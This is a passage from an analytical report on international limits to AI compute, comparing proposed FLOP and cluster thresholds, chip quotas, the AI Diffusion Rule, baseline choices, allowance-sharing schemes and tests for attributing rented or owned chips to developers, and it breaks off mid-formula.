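Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, warn that developers could also evade limits on runs and clusters by splitting a large job into many small ones that each stay within the rules. A cluster limit relies on keeping separate groups of chips from exchanging data fast enough to train one model together. Researchers at DeepMind have since trained models across separate groups with comparable results, using about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore use cluster limits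 only alongside a way to track total compute over time.

### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the estimated compute of Grok 4. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must give an international technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute before the run starts. Inspectors from the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing at the site, and the developer may use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission.

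A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers have published the parameters of many of these models, so no government could stop people from running those, but Scher and colleagues think it is still feasible to prevent large modifications.

Countries would also have to register every cluster above 16 H100e and move it into a declared facility within 120 days. The draft defines a cluster as chips that share a location, exchange more than 25 gigabits a second between machines, or work together on the same job. Owners of large data centres could keep their chips in place, while owners of small clusters might have to move theirs into a bigger centre and use them remotely.

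A cluster also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. This matters for chips whose rated speed understates what they can do. Ten H200s, for example, exceed the memory limit, even though the speed limit would allow sixteen. A standard rack of 72 GB200s comes to about 180 H100e, more than eleven times the speed limit.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. Other countries could join the council later. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. MIRI describes the starting thresholds as its "current best guess" in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

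Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but may not be able to sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

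Other countries would have a practical reason to join, because members could normally buy AI chips from one another but would refuse to sell them to non-members by default. The technical body would track each sale between members. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the Executive Council's unanimous approval even between members, because a country could otherwise join, build up its own chip industry, and then leave.

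The agreement sets a very low threshold for training but doesn't necessarily cap total compute. Registered chips may keep running existing models, and members may keep building more chips. The draft lets the Executive Council decide whether to limit yearly chip production to enough for replacing old chips and expanding modestly.

### What sixteen H100s can do

The registration limit is meant to make a banned training run impractically slow on unregistered chips. If a run takes F operations on n chips, its duration is:

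t = F ÷ (n × r × u)

At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, sixteen H100s do:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s

They would need about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or four years, to reach 10^24 FLOP, and about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP. At 8-bit precision, they would take half as long, and Scher and colleagues use this faster rate in their own calculation.

| Limit in the draft agreement | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at 16 bits | Time on 16 H100s at 8 bits |
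|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 15 days | 7 days |
| Further training of an existing model banned | 10^23 | 146 days | 73 days |
| Any training run banned | 10^24 | 4 years | 2 years |

A developer can't get around the thresholds by using the shorter format, because the agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation. But the format shortens the time a secret project would need, so the two-year figure is safer to plan around.

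The limit on modifying existing models would be much easier to break than the ban on new ones. A group with sixteen unregistered H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could exceed it in ten weeks. The group would also start from a finished model, possibly one trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Lowering the registration limit to 8 H100e, which Scher and colleagues think may become necessary, would extend the ten weeks to twenty, but governments would have to find many more small clusters.

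Better training methods would also weaken the limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends, after two years about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would achieve what had taken 10^24. Sixteen H100s could do that much training in under twelve weeks. The agreement therefore also restricts some research, including work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, training spread across distant sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

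### Other proposed thresholds

Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, and it requires countries to regulate those above 10^21 FLOP. The ban covers possessing and using a system as well as developing it, so countries would have to shut down models such as GPT-4, which Scher and colleagues would let people keep running. Countries would report where they have large concentrations of advanced chips, but the treaty wouldn't limit the number of chips or the speed of a cluster.

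The treaty also defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation. Developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so on a literal reading most training wouldn't count. Negotiators could fix this with a conversion rule, but the rule they chose would change the effective threshold. If two 16-bit operations counted as one 32-bit operation, for example, a developer could do 2 × 10^24 16-bit operations before reaching the ban.

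Miotti and several colleagues published a later plan, *A Narrow Path*, in 2025. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the plan would ban runs above 10^27 FLOP and speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, and require licensing from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s. The run limit is a thousand times higher than in the 2023 treaty, but the speed limit would make it slow to reach. A cluster running continuously at 10^19 FLOP/s, about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, would take 10^8 seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10^27 FLOP.

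Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, also proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP. That was more than any AI system had used when he wrote in 2025, and it is still twice the estimate for Grok 4. His speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s applies to running a model and is mainly meant to restrict how fast a finished AI system can work. It does much less to support the run limit than the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* does. About 100,000 H100s could reach 10^20 FLOP/s at their 16-bit peak, and training on them at that speed would reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months.

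Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP also covers more than a single training run. In the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, he counts all the computation that could have affected an AI output. If a small model learns from a large model's answers, the large model's training counts too. The total also includes the computation a system does on its own before producing the output, back to the last time a person significantly changed its input.

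Suppose a model's training used 9 × 10^26 FLOP, leaving 10^26 before the limit. At the maximum permitted speed, the model would use this up in 10^6 seconds, or less than twelve days. It would then need significant human input before it could continue. The rule would therefore restrict long periods of independent work by AI agents, which a limit on training alone would not.

His count still wouldn't limit a developer's total compute. Like the Frontier Model Forum's rules, it excludes trial models that people decide to discard. A developer with a million H100s could also run ten separate systems, each at about 10^20 FLOP/s.

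The limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues is harder to compare with the others. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban above 10^25 FLOP, and Koopmanschap worked on both papers. But in the earlier paper, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s as examples of thresholds in regulatory proposals that would trigger closer scrutiny. They argue for a threshold that an expert panel would revise as methods improve, so the 10^25 figure should be treated as uncertain.

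| Proposal | Runs banned above | Oversight of runs begins | Speeds banned above | Oversight of clusters or speeds begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | No limit | Large concentrations of chips, no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path*, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre, Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |
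| Al Ramiah and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^25 FLOP (uncertain) | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for existing models | 10^22 FLOP | No general limit | 16 H100e, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |

The bans' thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. A ban on training above 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model with a published compute estimate, while a ban above 10^24 FLOP would stop developers from repeating the training of most recent leading models.

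The proposals also differ in who has to act first. Aguirre would have the US government start by asking every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to stay below 10^27 FLOP. The government would encourage other countries to follow and warn that it might lift the limit if they refused. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate an international agency. Scher and colleagues also expect a full agreement to develop in stages, but the binding limits in their draft depend on the United States and China acting together.

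### Limiting the number of chips

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose the closest thing to a direct limit on the world's total. Countries or blocs would divide production quotas among their own manufacturers and adjust them as demand, risks and stockpiles change. They base this on the yearly quotas that the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets for controlled drugs, and on how oil-producing countries coordinate output through OPEC. Their example participants are the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. China isn't on that list, and a quota without it would leave Huawei free to expand.

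A production quota slows growth in the total but doesn't stop it. If a quota froze sales at their 2025 level of about 13 million H100e a year, the cumulative total would rise from 20 million to 46 million by the end of 2027, compared with more than 130 million if sales grew 2.5-fold a year. To keep the stock at 20 million, countries would have to make only enough chips to replace old ones, or about 4 million H100e a year if chips last five years.

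The quota would also have to account for chip speed, because replacing every H100 with a GB200 would multiply compute by about 2.5 without increasing the number of chips.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would use export licences to control who gets the chips, since production quotas don't, and would cap how many chips each buyer may purchase. An international council would set the categories of chips and buyers, and each country would issue its own licences.

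They also describe a licence that gives each chip a fixed number of operations, after which it stops or slows down severely until an authority renews the licence. This could let the authority limit how much chips are used, as well as how many there are. An H100 at 40% utilisation does about 1.2 × 10^22 operations a year. If the authority licensed only 6 × 10^21 a year for each of a million H100s, together they could do at most 6 × 10^27 operations a year, about half of what they could otherwise do. In an emergency, it could tighten the limit without removing any hardware.

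### Letting supervised compute grow

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, would instead let tracked compute keep growing under joint supervision by the United States and China. Countries would give up less than under a freeze on chips, but restraint would depend on whether the supervisors could control how a growing number of chips are used.

A larger stock of chips would also leave less time to respond if one country abandoned the arrangement. A million H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat Grok 4's training run in about 15 days. Ten million could in principle do it in a day and a half, though it would be hard to use that many efficiently on one run. Scher and colleagues call this problem "breakout", and their Executive Council could limit chip production for this reason.

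They also argue against letting AI development continue with the intention of stopping later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. If a dangerous model had already been trained, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as prevent the training of others, which would require more invasive supervision. This objection applies to Plan A only if its supervisors would let capabilities rise along with compute. If they allowed more chips but held back training, the main danger would be breakout.

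The breakout objection also applies to the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, because it leaves existing chips in place. They reply that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules should be enough to stop a country that breaks away. They also think it would be a waste to switch off chips that could safely run existing models. Supporters of supervised growth could make the same argument about verification and enforcement, but detecting and responding to a violation would have to be faster as the stock of chips grew.

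### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government tried to allot AI chips by country in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its AI Diffusion Rule was an export regulation, so it didn't need the consent of the countries whose supply it restricted. The rule measured chips in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Scher and colleagues also use this unit, and for an H100 at 16 bits it gives:

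989 × 16 = 15,824

The result is almost the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast with numbers half as long. This avoids the problem of choosing a precision, which affects any limit written in plain FLOP/s.

The rule divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies faced no cap. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Most other countries could each import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027:

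790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100e

That is about 3% of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards the total.

Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres that would not count towards these country totals. Authorised companies had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one other country. Those based in the United States also had to keep at least half of their AI compute there. An American company with a million H100e would have needed at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have placed up to 250,000 outside the United States and the allied countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of those other countries.

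Kumar and Manning note that the rule also used a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify "controlled models", which faced further requirements. The rule was meant to influence where chips went, and it didn't cap the world's compute, since the United States and its allies could keep adding chips without limit.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Because the allotments never became binding, there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

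## From what baseline should a limit be set?

Many limits would be set relative to a baseline, which is a past, present or projected level of compute. The choice of baseline can matter more than the size of the cut. If a government halved OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, the company would have 870,000 H100e. If it instead halved the forecasts for the end of 2027, the company would have between 6 and 14 million, more than triple its 2025 capacity. The AI Diffusion Rule used no baseline and gave most countries the same allotment of about 50,000 H100e, however many chips they already had.

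### What each baseline rewards

A government could cap a company at the compute it used in a past year. The government would need a full year of logs, which only the company has. This baseline favours companies that were already large and kept their chips busy. A company can't add jobs to a year that is over, but it can relabel the ones it ran. Under a cap on R&D compute, it would want auditors to count more of its past work, and less of its new work, as research. If the government announced the baseline year in advance, companies could also run pointless jobs on idle chips to raise their caps.

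Capacity on a set date is easier to check, because inspectors can compare a company's inventory with delivery records and the machines themselves. It also gives a growing company a much larger allowance. If OpenAI's capacity grew smoothly through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100e over the year, roughly half of what the company had on 31 December. A company could inflate the count by speeding up deliveries, keeping machines it would otherwise scrap, or renting chips for a few weeks around the date.

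A forecast of unrestricted use would need growth rates and construction plans, and it could be wrong by a factor of almost two after two years. Using it as the baseline would favour companies with ambitious plans, whether or not they could have carried them out. For example, OpenAI's figure of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 could mean 10 or 14, and OpenAI would have an incentive to say 14 if its allowance depended on the answer.

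A limit could also be set relative to the largest current model, for example by banning training runs that use more than a tenth of its training compute. This favours developers who are behind, since they can keep growing until they reach the limit. Developers rarely disclose the compute used for their leading models, so the data are poor. A developer could also raise the limit by wasting compute on one enormous run, unless the government fixed the reference model in advance. The size of the largest run may also be a weaker indicator of capability than it used to be. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that the assumptions behind training thresholds may be becoming less valid as developers rely more on inference.

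The remaining option is to use a measured level of capability as the baseline. The government would need to test companies' internal models, and the AI Futures Project suggests including private benchmarks so that companies can't prepare for the exact questions. If the limit were "no better than today's best model", developers would rush to finish new models before the measurement. Once the limit was in force, they would want their models to score badly. This baseline favours companies with efficient methods, who could reach the permitted level with less compute and use the rest for something else.

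Most of these baselines depend on what companies or countries declare about themselves. The plan for joint US-Chinese supervision seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, but Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two countries would still have to trust each other's baseline declarations. A country has a reason to overstate its compute if its allowance is a share of what it declares, and to hide chips if everything it declares is inspected.

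### A year's difference

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Moving the baseline from the first date to the second would therefore multiply the company's allowance by 4.5. At the same growth rate, moving it three months later would raise the allowance by nearly half. The one-year change matters more than the uncertainty in the estimate, since the top of the 90% interval for the end of 2025 is only 1.75 times the bottom.

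Slow negotiations make it harder to choose a baseline. Suppose governments choose today's capacity and take eighteen months to agree. If compute grows fourfold a year, companies will by then be using eight times the baseline, and the limit would force them to switch off seven-eighths of their chips. If governments instead use capacity on the day they sign, each company can raise its own limit by buying chips during the talks. Governments could avoid both problems by choosing a date that has already passed and multiplying each company's capacity on that date by a fixed factor. The allowance would be large enough that companies would not have to switch off most of their chips, and they could not increase it by buying more.

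### Why percentage limits loosen

The floors proposed by the AI Futures Project are percentages, so the compute left for capability research grows with the company. Suppose R&D takes a share s₀ of a company's compute before a rule and s₁ afterwards, and the company's total compute grows by a factor g each year. R&D compute returns to its old level after t years:

t = ln(s₀ ÷ s₁) ÷ ln g

If the rule halves R&D's share of compute and total compute grows fourfold a year, R&D compute returns to its earlier level in six months. The floors would leave 5% for capability research. If R&D had taken an assumed 60% before, the cut would be twelvefold, and growth would reverse it in about 21 months. If R&D had taken half, OpenAI's estimated share in 2025, that would take 20 months.

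The table compares these rules with two absolute caps that start at half the old level of R&D compute. One cap stays fixed and the other rises 1.5-fold a year. R&D compute just before the rule is indexed to 100, and total compute grows fourfold a year.

| Rule | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Returns to 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | – |
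| R&D share cut from 60% to 30% | 50 | 200 | 800 | 3,200 | 6 months |
| R&D share cut from 60% to 5% | 8 | 33 | 133 | 533 | 21 months |
| Fixed cap | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Never |
| Cap rising 1.5-fold a year | 50 | 75 | 113 | 169 | 21 months |

The 5% rule and the rising cap both let R&D compute return to its old level after about 21 months. The 5% rule is much stricter at first but much looser later, and by the third year it permits three times as much R&D compute as the rising cap.

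A percentage limit delays growth in R&D compute by a constant amount of time, six months or 21 months in these examples. An absolute cap that rises more slowly than the company's compute would have grown lengthens the delay each year. A government could get the same effect by repeatedly cutting the percentage, but if the company's total compute grew fourfold a year, holding R&D compute constant would mean cutting the limit from 5% to 1.25% after one year and to 0.3% after two. Calero suggests caps that rise at an adjustable rate, though he doesn't propose a figure.

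The formula probably overestimates how fast a strict percentage limit would loosen. Under the 70% and 25% floors, a company that wants one more chip for capability research has to add twenty chips, fourteen of them for customers and five for safety research. If it can't find enough paying customers, its total compute will grow more slowly. If total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost 33 months to offset the cut from 60% to 5%.

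Percentages work better when the aim is relative. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that the AI Diffusion Rule made US cloud companies keep half of their AI compute at home to preserve the country's position as the centre of frontier training. A percentage can do that however large the total becomes. But the rule's 7% limit for any one country outside the close allies would have allowed more compute there as companies grew. A company with four million H100e could have placed 280,000 in such a country, more than five times the country's fixed allotment.

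### How Scher and colleagues chose their thresholds

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model has been trained. They therefore based their thresholds, in FLOP, on existing models that seem safe. Their ban would begin at 10^24 FLOP, slightly below the training compute of several models near the frontier in August 2025. Training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

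The choice of reference models had a large effect on where the ban begins. The models chosen were efficient for their capabilities, and Grok 4 took more than a hundred times as much compute. The ban begins at a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute, whereas a third of Grok 4's would have been about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, above California's threshold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says it wanted the world to keep the most advanced AI it could have without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that predict how a model's text-prediction loss falls as its training compute rises, but it is hard to infer a model's real abilities from its loss, and the laws assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The institute compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff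 at an unknown distance, and concludes that the threshold should be well below the frontier.

It also expected the agreement to take one to two years to come into force, during which methods would improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, so most of the safety margin could be gone before the agreement began. The institute thinks the compute needed has recently been falling even faster.

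The threshold also depends on what the agreement is for. Someone worried about unemployment might want it low enough that no new model surpasses existing ones. The institute mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, and would accept some progress beyond today's models if it knew how much was safe.

The institute chose the 10^22 FLOP threshold, where monitoring begins, for more practical reasons. Models of that size have so far seemed harmless, and a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the threshold by accident. The institute gave less weight to ease of detection, which would have favoured higher thresholds because a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000. One reader of its explanation thought superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100. If so, no threshold of this kind could be enforced, and a plan would have to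 work without one.

The registration limit of 16 H100e was also a compromise, because a lower limit would give better protection but be harder to enforce. Data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Very few individuals own as many as 16 H100s.

One objection is that the limit is too low. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, sixteen H100s would need almost 2,000 years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. Because models of that size have not caused a catastrophe, the critic would allow about 64 H100s. Even if training methods became ten times more efficient, 64 H100s would take about 50 years to match that run.

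Scher and colleagues reply that the cluster limit is meant to enforce a ban at a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a run 500 times smaller, and that the calculation should assume 8-bit training, which is twice as fast. On those assumptions, 64 unregistered H100s could reach that threshold in six months, while 16 would need two years. The reply is sound if 10^24 FLOP is the right threshold. Someone who would let developers train at the present frontier could reasonably accept the larger clusters.

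### Sharing out a total

If a government limits the total compute of several companies, it also has to divide that total among them. The table shows three ways to divide 6.1 million H100e, the estimated combined compute of five frontier developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | In proportion to capacity at the end of 2024 | In proportion to capacity at the end of 2025 | Equally |
|---|---|---|---|
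| OpenAI | 1.61 million | 1.74 million | 1.23 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.75 million | 1.58 million | 1.23 million |
| Anthropic | 0.87 million | 1.19 million | 1.23 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.04 million | 1.00 million | 1.23 million |
| xAI | 0.85 million | 0.62 million | 1.23 million |

Anthropic gains most from the later date, because it grew fastest in 2025, while xAI loses most. An equal split among the five companies would double xAI's compute and cut OpenAI's by 30%. A sixth company would get nothing if allowances followed past capacity, but an equal split among six would give it about a million H100e. That would tempt many companies to call themselves frontier developers.

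In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose tradable allowances for running models, mainly to reduce energy use and help smaller companies. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would damage research. They reject giving every company an equal share as unfair, because a company like OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to turn some away, while a smaller company such as Harvey AI might have allowances to spare.

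They also consider "grandfathering", in which each company receives a fraction of its past use, but prefer a method that rewards efficiency. Let O be the number of operations a company performs, B a benchmark for the energy each operation should take, and C an adjustment that the government can make for individual companies. The company's energy allowance A is:

A = O × B × C

Suppose the benchmark is 4 joules per trillion operations and C is 1. A company that needs only 3 joules can sell a quarter of its allowance, while one that needs 5 has to buy an extra quarter. An efficient new company could therefore earn money from the scheme.

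But this formula doesn't cap total compute, because a company that performs more operations receives a larger allowance. If all the companies quadrupled their operations while the government tightened the benchmark by 10%, the total allowance would still grow 3.6-fold. To cap the total, the government would have to shrink each company's allowance so that together they fit a fixed amount.

Using past operations for O would limit growth more, but mostly for new and fast-growing companies. Bornstein and Bedi mention that Europe's carbon market uses a two-year rolling average of output. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, the average of its previous two years is 16% of its present use. For a company growing 1.5-fold, it is 56%. A company in its first year has no past operations, so the government would need to hold back a reserve for new companies. A reserve of 5% of the 6.1 million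 H100e would be about 300,000, half of what xAI had at the end of 2025.

If allowances are auctioned, a company doesn't need a record of past compute use to get them. But a new company would have to bid against the richest companies in the industry before it had much revenue. If an allowance cost as much as renting the chip, about $1.95 per H100e-hour, the right to use 100,000 H100e would cost $1.7 billion a year on top of the rent. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances because companies might move abroad to avoid paying.

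Their own model suggests that giving allowances away doesn't weaken the incentive to use less. Let a be the cost of an operation, b the market price of an allowance to perform it, and k a measure of how quickly the benefit of more compute runs out. A company then performs x operations:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. If k is 1 and an allowance costs as much as the operation itself, use falls by 29%, whether the company received its allowances free or bought them. But free allowances make their recipients richer. The model assumes that every company can afford what it needs, which may not be true of a start-up.

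### Warships, CFCs and carbon

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American proposal based the limits on the navies' existing strength, and the negotiators argued over whether unfinished ships counted. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had commissioned less than three weeks before the conference opened. In exchange, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. The five countries also exchanged inventories of their capital ships, and the treaty listed by name the ones they had to scrap.

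Unfinished data centres would cause a similar argument, but over a larger share of capacity. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, the capacity due to open in the next twelve months is three times what it already has. Fixed ratios would also suit chips less well than they suited battleships, because chips may last five years, while the treaty generally let navies replace battleships only after twenty.

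Japan resented being limited to three-fifths of the American tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave. A ratio based on existing AI compute would be far more unequal. Going by Epoch AI's estimates of where chips have gone since 2022, China would get about a seventh of the American allowance.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, limited ozone-damaging chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). For most developed countries the baseline was 1986, a year that had already ended, so nobody could inflate it by producing more, although the protocol let countries add output from some factories already under construction. Developing countries got a later baseline, their average consumption from 1995 to 1997. They could have raised it by consuming more in those years, but the protocol also set a ceiling of 0.3 kilograms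 per person.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency gave existing producers and importers of ozone-depleting chemicals tradable allowances based on their 1986 volumes. As supply shrank and prices rose, these allowances became valuable, and Congress taxed the chemicals partly to recover the windfall. Free allowances for compute could enrich the leading AI developers in the same way.

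CFC use was growing by only a few per cent a year, so a freeze at the 1986 level was a modest first step. If a company's compute was growing fourfold a year, a freeze at the previous year's level would cut it by three-quarters. The CFC baseline also mattered less over time because governments went on to phase CFCs out almost completely. A cap on compute that was meant to last would keep the advantages and mistakes of its baseline for as long as it stayed in force.

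The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set developed countries' greenhouse gas limits for 2008 to 2012 mostly as percentages of their 1990 emissions, ranging from 92% for the European Union to 110% for Iceland. An old baseline could work because national emissions rarely change by more than a few per cent a year. If compute grew fourfold a year, it would be about 70 billion times its baseline level after 18 years, the time between Kyoto's baseline and the first year of its limits.

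Russia's emissions fell by about a third after the Soviet economy collapsed, but its limit was set at its 1990 level, so it had a large surplus that it could sell without making any cuts. Several other former communist countries chose base years before 1990, when their industries were still producing more. If allowances depended on past compute use, a developer that gave up frontier research would have a similar surplus and could sell it to a rival, which could then expand without anyone cutting back.

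## Whose compute is added together?

Once a government has a baseline, it has to decide which chips count towards each company's limit. The company that owns a chip may not be the one that rents it, decides what it runs or profits from the results. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. A cap that counted only the chips a company owns would therefore hardly restrict either of them, although they had access to an estimated 1.74 million and 1.19 million H100e, respectively, at the end of 2025.

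### Four tests for assigning compute

A regulator could assign compute by ownership, rental, operational control or benefit from the output. Ownership is probably the easiest to check, because it leaves sales records, but it can be shared. Outside investors or data-centre builders jointly own some of xAI's data centres, and the same will be true of Meta's Hyperion site. Epoch AI therefore assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. Relying on ownership also causes a problem for Calero's rough check on R&D compute. He would subtract a company's inference compute from the total it owns, which would give a negative number for Anthropic.

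Under a rental test, chips count against whoever pays to use them. Under a test of operational control, they count against whoever can decide how they are used next, and in particular whoever could move them from serving customers to research. Under a benefit test, they count against the company whose models, products or revenue the work improves. The table applies all four tests to real arrangements. Some of the entries on control are inferences, because the contracts are private.

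| Chips | Owner | Who pays to use them | Who decides what they run | Who benefits from the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, rented to Anthropic | SpaceX, perhaps with investors | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Microsoft's chips running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers | Microsoft, or a company it rents from | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft and, until April 2026, OpenAI |
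| Cloud companies' chips running Anthropic's models for their own customers | The cloud company | Anthropic | Probably the cloud company | Both |
| Google's chips running DeepMind's experiments | Google | Google | Google | Google |
| Google's chips rented to Anthropic | Google | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI points out that this is almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in all of 2025. Colossus 1 had about 276,000 H100e, equal to 23% of Anthropic's estimated total at the end of 2025. Under an ownership test, the rented chips would count against SpaceX, xAI's parent, and Anthropic could rent as many more as it could afford without using any of its allowance. Under all the other tests, the chips would count against Anthropic, as long as "benefit" means benefit from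 the work done on them. If "benefit" included rental income, every cloud company would share responsibility for its customers' research.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells access to its own customers. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's published power figures probably leave this compute out. In May 2026, Epoch estimated that including this compute would add around 25% to OpenAI's total, or at most 50%, but its later documentation treats 25% as a high estimate. For the end of 2025, 25% would be about 435,000 H100e. OpenAI probably can't move these chips to research, so a control test would assign them to Microsoft.

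Under a benefit test, the compute counted as OpenAI's could change even if the same chips kept running the same models. OpenAI used to receive 20% of Microsoft's revenue from selling OpenAI's models, but it has received none since the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. If a regulator assigned compute in proportion to revenue, 87,000 of the 435,000 H100e would have counted as OpenAI's before the new agreement and none afterwards.

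Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models in a similar way, but Anthropic pays for the chips, records all the revenue as its own and then gives the cloud companies a share. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so it includes this compute in Anthropic's total but excludes the equivalent compute from OpenAI's. The cloud companies' share was $360 million in 2025. If that was 20% to 40% of the sales, customers spent between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses a figure of roughly $1 billion and infers that these sales took about 10% of Anthropic's compute.

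This difference in accounting affects how the two companies compare. By the published estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Excluding cloud companies' sales from both totals raises the ratio to 1.6, and including them in both raises it to 1.8. A regulator dividing a fixed total between the two companies would have to choose one rule for both, and each company would prefer the rule that gave it the larger baseline.

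At Google, the chip owner and the AI developer are parts of the same company. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used an estimated 1.58 million of them. Counting all of Google's chips as DeepMind's would more than double the lab's total and include chips used for advertising and chips that Anthropic rents. But if only DeepMind's present share were counted, Google could move chips from advertising to DeepMind without buying anything or signing a contract.

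One solution is to make Google as a whole responsible for the limit but count only the chip-hours it uses for frontier AI. That requires a definition of frontier AI, and Epoch AI admits it has none that would separate frontier AI from work such as video generation.

The best test depends on what the limit is for. A cap on research compute should count the chips a developer controls, because the danger comes from any chips it could use for research. Calero's rule for R&D compute combines control with benefit. If a government wants to limit how many copies of a powerful model are running, it should count all the compute running that model, whoever operates it, so Microsoft's chips running an OpenAI model would count as much as OpenAI's own. For a quota on chip sales, counting by ownership is enough.

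### How double counting enters a total

Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a mistake of about 1 million H100e in its estimate of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI starts from the number of chips sold, assigns as many as it can to named owners, and puts the rest in a category called "Other". If T is the total sold and Nᵢ is the number that named owner i has, then:

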